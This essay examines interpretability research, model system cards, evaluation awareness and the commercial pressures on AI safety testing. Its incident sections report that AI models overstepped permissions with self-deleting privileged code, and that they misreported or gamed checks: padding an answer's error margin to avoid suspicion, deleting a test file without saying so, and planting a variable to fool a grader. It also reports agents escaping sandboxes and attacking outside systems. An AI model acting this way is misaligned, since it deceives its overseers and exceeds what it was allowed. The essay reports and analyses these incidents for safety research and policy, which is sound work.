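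An internal inspection could have helped with that only if it had predicted the behaviour from training episodes or short tests. Most of the tools Anthropic used show what a model is computing on a given input, so they reveal little about a rare action until something triggers it. Anthropic has said it will repeat the check for future models, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the software its agents actually use.

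### What the activations showed during the incidents

Once monitoring had found the incidents, researchers could examine the model's activations from the moments it misbehaved. In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to insert code that would run with greater privileges, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. In a comment, it wrote that the deletion was meant to keep later file comparisons tidy. But features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as it wrote the clean-up step, and the verbalizer described the step as a way to avoid detection. Someone reading only the code and its comment could easily have accepted the stated reason.

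In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. It submitted that answer but gave a wider margin of error than it needed, to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. The activations helped to separate the accident from what followed, but the deception was already visible in the model's written reasoning, where it discussed how precise it could be without looking implausible.

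The evidence from other sessions was less clear. In one, an automatic safeguard stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script, and the model agreed that the block was right. It then wrote a version that left a place for the user to add the same setting later. Features for secrecy and breaking rules were active, although its text mentioned neither, but the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic thinks the model represented the fact that it was getting around a check without representing this as wrong. In a fourth session, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials, and neither tool clearly showed that the model represented this as forbidden.

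According to the card's opening summary, activations during the cover-ups indicated that the model was aware its actions were deceptive. The first two sessions support this fairly well, but the other two show why the claim shouldn't be extended to reckless behaviour in general. Researchers also chose these sessions because they already knew something had gone wrong, and it is easier to find a feature that fits a known misdeed than to detect an unknown one from the model's features.

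During training, Anthropic recorded the highest level that selected features reached in each episode and flagged episodes whose levels were in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Even if nothing were wrong, one feature would flag about 3,000 of 300,000 episodes. In many flagged episodes, the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction, so another program grouped the flagged episodes and discarded the uninteresting groups before people reviewed the rest. This process found real problems. In one episode, flagged by a feature for strategic manipulation, the model searched for files that explained how its work would be graded.

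### Whether the features caused the behaviour

To learn what drove the destructive actions, researchers took real coding sessions, cut them off just before the damage and had the model continue from there many times. They then altered its activations to see which changes made the damage more or less likely.

Steering the model with directions associated with calm and contentment made destructive actions more common, while directions for frustration, paranoia, caution and perfectionism made them less common. Anthropic suspects that the positive directions push the model to act at once, while the others make it stop and reason, which usually brings up the risks. Even without steering, the positive directions were on average more active just before a destructive action, and the negative and cautious ones less active.

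In the session with the login credentials, weakening a feature for unsafe and risky code stopped the search, because the model no longer considered it and worked on the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the search, because the model recognised the danger and refused to continue. In some other sessions, a moderate increase made bad behaviour more likely, while a larger one led to refusal. An inspector who sees this feature become active therefore can't tell from its level alone whether the model is about to do something dangerous or refuse.

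The researchers had less success in explaining how training had produced the behaviour, which a developer needs to know to remove a fault. They compared the final model with the version before post-training and found that cheating on tasks and overstepping instructions had increased the most, while concealment and destructive actions had fallen slightly. They had trouble connecting these changes with particular features, whose effects often changed during training. In some cases they learned more by searching the training data for phrases and commands that appeared in the bad behaviour than by using Anthropic's interpretability tools.

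### Hidden thoughts about a grader

The best argument for the tools comes from episodes in which the model's text revealed no motive. In one, the model had to complete a task without using macros, small programs that automate steps in an application. It used them anyway, and began its script with an unused variable that falsely indicated it had not used any. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a trick for misleading whatever program checked the work, though the model had written nothing about being checked.

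In another episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted the file containing that test and did not mention the deletion in its report. In its written reasoning, it argued that removing a file is different from modifying one. The verbalizer's output mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, including a worry about being penalised for deleting tests. The autoencoder showed features for rule-breaking but none for graders. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because the grader came up on so many tokens, and suspects that its autoencoder was too small to have learned a grader feature.

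Anthropic did not test whether these hidden references to a grader affected what the model did. The instructions for the second task mentioned a reward, so the references could have been a by-product of a setting that plainly involved grading.

Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found by monitoring features, but it never rewarded or penalised the features themselves. This preserves part of the independence Amodei asked for in 2025.

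### What internal evidence contributed to the decision

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skills, which the company had judged by watching what the model could do. The inspection findings did not determine who would get access.

Internal evidence had more influence on the separate question of whether the model might act against its developer's wishes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the card, estimates how likely the model is to attempt something seriously harmful, and then how likely the attempt is to get past monitoring and security. For the first estimate, the company relied on its audits, records from training and internal use, and its experience with earlier models. Anthropic argued that if an earlier model had been pursuing a hidden goal, it would have slipped up in heavy use and somebody would have noticed. The company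 gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on its predecessor than earlier models had been on theirs.

The argument from experience is weakest, and inspecting activations could add the most, when a model deliberately appears harmless until it can safely act otherwise. Anthropic says only that it was "further reassured" by the "limited amount" of such work it had done on recent models. It rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

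### A risk rating that changed after the incidents

Anthropic continued to describe the risk as very low into the summer. Its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's benefit, and that interpretability evidence indicated it was aware at the time that these actions crossed a line. Like Claude Opus 4.8, it also often recognised tests without saying so in its output. In July, the card for Claude Opus 5 repeated the very low rating for Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and Anthropic found "no new concerning alignment properties" in Opus 5.

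Disclosures that summer revealed that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to measure what the agents could do without letting them affect anyone outside. On 1 September, in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

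The incidents show that the assessments had not given Anthropic enough information to settle on the right level of confidence. They do not prove that the earlier rating was wrong, because it concerned catastrophes and these were not catastrophes. The interpretability finding about Mythos 5 was consistent with what happened, since a model can represent an action as forbidden and still take it, but the company could not use the finding to predict where or when the model would do so. Part of the failure also lay outside the models. Knowledge of a model's activations will not reveal that its test environment is connected to the internet by mistake.

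### Fewer escapes and more suspicion

By November, Anthropic was testing its models for this kind of behaviour in more than 1,800 scenarios. The tests ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computer environment), and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

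Over the same period, the models became more likely to treat their tests as tests. For Mythos 5.2, an automated investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the main behavioural audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connected the awareness to a definite choice the model made. Three recent models have results for both measures:

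| Model | Used something outside the sandbox | Awareness score of 6 or more in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

The two columns come from different tests, so the table can't show that awareness caused the improvement. Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, escapes fell by more than four fifths while awareness hardly changed, which suggests that other factors mattered more. Anthropic acknowledges that its models' growing suspicion of being tested makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real settings. Both forms of the 5.2 model voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model.

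The awareness scores come from the system card for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the card for reporting how often awareness shaped a choice but little or nothing about which way or by how much. A score of 6 or more could mean that a model that suspected a test refused a harmful request it would otherwise have accepted, or only that it added a sentence saying the scenario looked artificial.

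Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 1% of audit transcripts, all of them among the 57% with low awareness scores. If it would have misbehaved at the same rate in the other 43% had it not suspected a test, its true rate of misbehaviour is 1% ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8%. If it would have misbehaved in all of them, the true rate is 44%. The audit results are consistent with both rates and anything in between. The 44% rate is very unlikely, given how well these models usually behave in ordinary use, but the awareness scores alone cannot rule it out.

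The experiment Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview would help answer this, because it compares a model's behaviour with and without the suspicion. cheema also finds the wording of the 43% figure confusing, and the 29% figure for Mythos Preview has a similar problem. The two figures can't be read as a trend, because the earlier 43% covers conversations with any sign of unwritten awareness, while the 29% covers transcripts in which awareness appeared to affect a choice.

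### Whether the conclusions are too confident

A card can report each result accurately and still state a stronger conclusion than the results support. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows where this could happen. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. The report supports this with four other claims. Two of them, based on experience with earlier models and on the alignment assessment, are that such misalignment is "unlikely". The other two, based on attempts to train bad models on purpose and on a review of the real training, are that it is only "somewhat unlikely".

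Four weaker arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the first leaves a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that each of the other three provides evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. The odds then become 1 to 108, and the chance of misalignment falls below 1%. But if those three share a weakness, so that together they count as only one, the odds are 1 to 12 and the chance is nearly 8%.

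Evaluation awareness could cause the same error in more than one kind of evidence. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them would do well in the alignment assessment, and the apparently good record of earlier models may depend partly on similar tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation in its report that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than it believes. Heavy monitored use by staff is a better safeguard against this shared error, because they give the model real work and it seldom appears to suspect a test during that work.

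Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low. He is more critical of how the company reaches such ratings, which he calls "ultimately a function of vibes", though he thinks the resulting decisions are usually good. His description fits the alignment ratings quite well, because no measured quantity separates "very low" from "low". Internal readings give the people who make the judgement more to consider, but no agreed result would require them to change a rating.

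### A release that tests stopped

OpenAI reported evaluation awareness of 9.6% for GPT-6 Astra, counting only cases where the model's written reasoning showed that it recognised the test. Anthropic's figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2 comes from the model's activations in different scenarios, so the lower figure doesn't show that Astra recognises fewer tests.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal safety tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI could act on this finding about the model's behaviour without a full explanation of what inside the model had caused it.

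A developer needs much less understanding of a model to hold it back than to release it. If an agent oversteps its instructions in 50 of 1,000 tests, the developer has good evidence of a fault without knowing the cause, even if the model recognised every test. If it oversteps in none, the usual doubts about a clean record remain, including whether the tests covered the kind of long session in which problems arose with Mythos Preview. An explanation of the overstepping would still help OpenAI decide what to do next, because retraining might only teach the model to hide the tendency during tests.

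## How urgency and commercial interest affect research and testing

The methods that helped most in Anthropic's inspections were partial. A direction for test awareness, or a rough description of a few activations, could change what researchers believed about a model even though most of it remained unexplained. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now concentrate on such results and have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because they may not have time to finish that work.

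### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed its aims over the past year. The team would now work directly on problems blocking a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. It would choose problems where experience with a model's internals is an advantage, and judge its progress by tests with a clear result.

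Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but it rose to about 8% when Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The suppression worked best with a direction in the model's activations that came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did not produce a more effective one.

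The 8% may not be the model's true rate, since, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge, side effects of the intervention are hard to rule out. But the experiment did show that the 0% was unreliable, even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of how Sonnet recognised a test.

Researchers adopted the new aims partly because the models had changed. Earlier models rarely schemed, cheated or noticed tests, so researchers had little of this behaviour to study. Current models do all three at least occasionally, and researchers can plant further faults. The other reason was disappointment, at DeepMind and elsewhere, with the progress of reverse-engineering. Besides superposition, the errors that autoencoders leave and the cost of training readable models, Nanda and colleagues describe two further obstacles. First, an agent's behaviour develops over many tokens, conversation turns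 and uses of software, so it is far more complicated than one pass through the network. Second, when researchers switch off one component of a network, others may take over its function, so the experiment understates what the first component was doing.

The team also blames its own way of measuring progress. It spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders, though nobody knew how good a score had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. It learned more from practical comparisons in which simpler methods outperformed autoencoders.

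Each project now starts from a goal that matters for future models, such as stopping them from behaving differently in tests. The team then picks a "proxy task" that measures progress towards that goal on a current model. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but they aim to stop after two weeks and look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found.

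A proxy task can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write about their decision to lie. It could get a perfect score on a test made up of such models and still fail to detect real strategic deception.

Urgency is one reason, but not the only one, to favour research that produces useful, testable results early. Suppose a ten-year programme has a 30% chance of producing a reliable scan for deception, and a 70% chance of finishing only after dangerous systems arrive. If the two are independent, the chance of having the scan in time is only 9%. Nanda and colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years, and particularly value work that pays off within two to five. But they say they would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because they think research progresses faster when researchers regularly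 put it to tests it could fail.

Pragmatic interpretability has gained some recognition outside DeepMind. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists it as a separate research agenda.

### Why Nanda doubts that inspection can be reliable

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had published a post called *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* in May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay on the urgency of interpretability. He argued that an inspection must have an extremely low error rate to justify trusting a very capable model, and that interpretability is not on course to achieve one.

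The tools for inspecting models make errors that researchers do not know how to remove. More fundamentally, to show that a model has no mechanism for deception, an inspector would have to account for everything in the network, including the parts that nobody can yet explain. Methods developed on today's models may also fail on more capable ones that represent things differently.

Nanda expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to be highly reliable alone. A deceptive model, if capable enough, could pass behavioural tests. He would use interpretability as one of several layers of defence, to supplement behavioural tests and help explain strange results.

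Nanda has since put the point more bluntly. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability "probably dead". *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes a passage in which Nanda says that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he sees no realistic prospect of the robust guarantees some people want from the field.

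Like Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection, the argument is stronger against guarantees than against the scan Amodei asked for. A scan that caught nine in ten deceptive models would fail Nanda's standard, because the tenth could do enormous damage. But it would be far better than anything developers have now, and it might well count as detecting "most model problems". Amodei and Nanda therefore disagree less about what interpretability can do than the titles of their pieces suggest. They disagree more about how much a developer could trust a clean result.

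### Anthropic's new priorities

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that the team had concentrated on a long-term programme to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. It now gives more attention to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science on how models think and how training in one setting affects their behaviour in others.

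Jack Lindsey, who led much of the work on tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives reasons based more on the needs of Anthropic's safety staff than on disappointment. He says they need to understand misaligned behaviour when it occurs, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how changes in training will affect the next model.

Models' written reasoning has meanwhile become a less dependable source of evidence about how they think. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported falling monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. If monitors that read text miss more, developers need monitors that read activations. Lindsey says one of the team's two main practical aims is to monitor for misalignment that the model does not put into words.

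The other is to trace unwanted behaviour to its cause. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents often need to find out what the model represented when it acted, or what in its instructions and surroundings led it to act. Lindsey's team has put a lot of work into these investigations, including one into an incident in cyber testing involving the UK AI Security Institute.

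The update appeared four weeks before 2027 began, which invites a comparison with Amodei's target. Monitoring for hidden misalignment is close to what he wanted interpretability to do. Investigating incidents serves a different purpose, because the investigators already know that something went wrong. Their findings can improve the training of the next model but come too late to affect the decision to release the model that caused the incident.

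### The case for continuing the ambitious programme

Nanda and colleagues argue that a researcher choosing a project will probably do more good with a practical task on a modern model than with reverse-engineering. They do not claim that reverse-engineering is useless or should stop. They call it one bet among several and say they cannot rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment.

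This kind of argument depends on what other researchers are doing. When most of the field worked on reverse-engineering, one more person added little. If the two best-known company teams leave that ambitious work and others follow, the next person to take it up will add more than before, and the advice could eventually reverse.

The possible reward is also much larger. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* says that if researchers solved interpretability, they could switch off the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deceiving, find out exactly why it did something strange, and watch every deployed copy with a nearly perfect brain scan. A probe or steering direction found in an afternoon will not make this possible by itself. Cammarata's work on neurons has made some people more hopeful. Goodfire, the start-up where he works, has already recorded activations from a model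 with a trillion parameters, IBTimes UK reports, but activations are easier to record than to interpret.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to its style of reasoning. He argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that their discoverers could seldom have predicted their uses. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them, and then having to consider only plans that would work within ten years. He worried that a generation of safety researchers had given up on understanding intelligence without noticing.

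Other commenters replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could reduce the risk substantially even if they never solve alignment. One pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also produced the AI systems now worrying everyone. Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, welcomed the change of direction and thanked Nanda for announcing it openly, adding that "most people pivot quietly".

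*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* more specifically criticizes the use of practical tests to compare interpretability with black-box methods. Interpretability researchers have to build tools and get access to activations, while black-box methods require neither. Research then survives if it scores well enough, the article argues, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. In its view, natural language autoencoders fail on both performance and understanding, because they make things up and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given statement.

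Nanda and colleagues' partial answer is that a proxy task can itself measure understanding. A researcher who claims to know why a model deceives its user should be able to find a small change to the prompt that stops the deception. OpenAI researchers passed a test of this sort when they correctly predicted that their sparse model would fail on long nested lists. But they didn't have to show that their method beat a probe, and a team that must show useful results within 18 months might never start such a project.

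### What a delay costs a developer

Studying a model takes time, even with the best tools. A developer that takes longer to do this bears most of the losses from the delay, while other people receive much of the benefit.

Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $30 billion in April 2026, more than triple the figure at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). That is about $580 million a week. If a new model would raise a company's revenue from that level by 10%, each week of delay would cost about $58 million in revenue, and six weeks would cost about $350 million.

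Suppose that delaying a release for six more weeks of study would cost a company $350 million but prevent $1 billion of expected harm. The company would have borne $200 million of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers, so waiting would leave it $150 million worse off, while the people it protects would gain $800 million. If its researchers also discovered how a fault in the model arose and published the explanation, rivals could use it without having waited.

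A developer with the most capable model may also lose its lead if it spends several more weeks studying the model before release. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into an index of model capability. It found that the lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Such short leads can also be an argument for patience. A company that loses the lead has a good chance of regaining it with a later model, and customers don't switch suppliers every time the top model on the index changes. If every developer waited seven weeks longer, their ranking would hardly change. But a developer that waits alone can't be sure the others will do the same.

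Mathur reports that when Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months.

There is some disagreement about whether a cautious company needs to be ahead. In a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin says Anthropic has commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei's own strategy doesn't seem to require being first. He calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market-like forces to spread them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that Amodei admits this can also work from second place. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's own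 race towards more powerful AI encourages others to race, which is not worthwhile if the standards it spreads are too low.

Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission, and he gives the delay of Mythos as an example. Mowshowitz accepts that such choices came at substantial cost, but he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

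Anthropic has also filed to go public. In April, Observer put its possible valuation at up to $630 billion. Future shareholders will presumably care about release dates, and some staff already felt pressure before the filing. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, left in February 2026. In a farewell post quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The Decoder connects this with growing commercialisation. There is no mention of a specific model or test in the quoted passage, so it is evidence of general pressure but little evidence about whether Anthropic cut any particular inspection short.

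### How long testers get

The best-known report of shortened testing is the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, published in April 2025 and based on interviews with people who knew the company's procedures. According to the article, staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models, compared with several months in the past. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model then close to release, had less than a week. One tester of GPT-4, released in 2023, had had six months and recalled that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work. Testers with only a week would have missed those capabilities unless their methods had improved.

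OpenAI replied that better methods, including automated tests, had reduced the time it needed, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The newspaper also reported that some tests used earlier snapshots instead of the version released. OpenAI said the two were basically identical.

A program can run tests in an afternoon that once took a team a month, so the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of how many situations the tests cover. But automation mainly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed. When people find a dangerous capability after two months, they have often spent much of that time working out what to try.

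Release dates provide more recent evidence. Six weeks passed between the start of Mythos Preview's internal use and its system card. Dates in The Indian Express suggest that about 6 to 14 weeks passed between the end of Mythos 5.2's training run and its public release. These intervals are the most time that could have been available for studying the finished models, because they include further training and launch preparation. They can't be compared directly with the Financial Times' figures, which describe how long particular testers had access, so they don't show whether testing across the industry has become shorter or longer since April 2025.

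Interpretability is especially sensitive to such schedules because so much of the work is still done by people. Ten researchers tracing circuits for 40 hours a week would have 2,800 hours over seven weeks. If each graph takes two hours and a quarter of the graphs give a satisfying explanation, as in the work on Haiku, they would explain about 350 tokens of output. With only one week, they would explain about 50. Automated labelling would raise both numbers, though the researchers would need more time to check the labels.

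### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times article, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update had passed the company's tests, but it flattered users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to restore the old version on 28 April and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

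The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers to correct ones, and OpenAI believes the new reward weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, the new version did well on the standard automated tests, and a small number of users who received it in a trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and did not identify flattery as the problem. None of the tests used in release decisions measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

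The company then announced several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only a tester's impression and the measurements looked good.
- It would add tests for flattery to those it uses in release decisions.
- It would give more weight to people who talk with the model before launch, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early.
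- It would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

Nothing in the account suggests that a few more weeks of the same tests would have helped. The trial measured whether users liked the model, which is close to what a business wants to know. Flattery raises that score, so a longer trial might only have made OpenAI more confident. The testers who noticed something would have benefited from a way to identify it. Inspecting the model's activations might have helped, since Anthropic had found a feature for flattery in Claude 3 Sonnet a year earlier, but it is unknown whether this would have worked on GPT-4o.

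OpenAI could correct this mistake in days because the fault was obvious to millions of people. Users would not have reported a fault that the model concealed.

### Customers who pay for explanations

Companies can also have a commercial reason to fund interpretability research. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. He told competitors who didn't want this to happen to invest more in interpretability themselves. Mortgage lending is an obvious market, since lenders may have to explain their decisions.

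In the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two quantitative analysts at Barclays discussed their own method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. Their interest suggests some demand for interpretability from a company that uses AI but does not build frontier models, though it doesn't establish that the bank relies on the method.

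Investors have also put money into the field. IBTimes UK reports that Goodfire had a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026, eight months before Cammarata published his essay on neurons. OpenAI later held talks with the start-up about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. A deal could give Goodfire's researchers access to OpenAI's unreleased models and far more computing power. It could also leave one company in control of methods that other developers and independent auditors would like to use.

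Competition for staff has a similar effect. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have the same influence. If enough researchers prefer employers that take interpretability seriously, a company may fund it solely to recruit them.

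Customers' needs overlap only partly with those of developers deciding whether to release a model. A bank needs an explanation of a model's decision about a particular applicant. It has less reason to pay for a search for hidden goals that may never affect its business, and the people those goals would harm may not be anyone's customers. Developers can also use a better understanding of networks to make models more capable. That would bring in money for research, but the next model could arrive sooner, leaving less time to study it.

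A company also has an interest in which explanation of its model's behaviour people believe. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said that incidents in which Claude had hacked outside organisations were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests and were not a sign of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to Calvin's list. Lindsey wants his team to help explain the causes of misalignment clearly to the public. That would be more valuable if researchers outside the company could examine the same activations and challenge the explanation.

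### What the figures on staff and money show

Wiblin writes that mechanistic interpretability has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Observer reports that Anthropic alone had about 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, more than double the number a few months earlier. Many of them work outside research, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of scale. Goodfire's valuation was about 0.2% of the highest Observer mentions for Anthropic, but valuations reflect the earnings investors expect and are a poor guide to research spending.

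The most important comparison is between the staff and computing power each leading developer devotes to interpretability and what it devotes to making its models more capable, but there appear to be no reliable public figures for this. Calvin's list mentions Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its very heavy internal use of computing power to speed up AI research, but gives no separate amount for interpretability.

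The best recent figures cover safety work as a whole. According to Mathur, by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was then moving more than 100 others. A hundred people would be about 4% of its staff at the end of 2025, and a smaller share if the company has kept growing. Some of them may work on interpretability, but the announced work ranges from protecting the model's parameters against theft to fixing faults in internal software.

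## Promises, pauses and laws that could give researchers time

Moving staff to safety work helps less if the next model arrives before they have studied the last one. Companies can promise to hold a model back, or they can stop work when something goes wrong, and governments can require them to do either. In 2026 the leading companies weakened some of their promises but also stopped or delayed training several times.

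### Promises with exits

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

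Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now publishes plans for its safety work and regular risk reports, such as the one from August 2026. Nathan Calvin listed the change among his criticisms of the company. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz, who reproduces their exchange.

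The reasoning is plausible, but little of the original promise remains. The lead in model capability has typically lasted about seven weeks, so a company that pauses only when it is well ahead would seldom have to pause.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar exit clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, so it may change or remove the clause. OpenAI was still using the framework's risk levels in September, when it classified GPT-6 Astra.

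Exit clauses like these can reinforce one another. Without breaking any promises, one company could release a model with weak safeguards, a second could lower its own requirements in response, and a third could then decide that it can't wait any longer.

### OpenAI's pauses

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did more to slow OpenAI than any written policy had. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

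A second pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, paused other work on its most capable models and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

In April 2025 Amodei doubted that any slowdown was possible, so OpenAI's two pauses in one summer are notable, especially with so much revenue at stake. But OpenAI paused because it had failed to contain its agents, so better network restrictions could justify resuming the work even if nobody could explain why the agents had attacked anyone.

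Some employees wanted a way to slow down before the next incident. In July, staff at several AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing development. It did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that signers he had talked to didn't want a pause, but wanted the option to pause later, with support from a third party.

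### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting slower progress. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

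He also said he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because models at that time could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared it to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the behaviour that researchers need to explain, and he thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to use that time for work that includes interpretability, alignment and more testing.

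This argument for slowing down is better than the one in his 2025 essay because it covers what researchers would do with the time. Researchers can study such behaviour in capable models only if companies have already built those models and allow access to them, so slowing the next model helps most if the current one stays available for experiments.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

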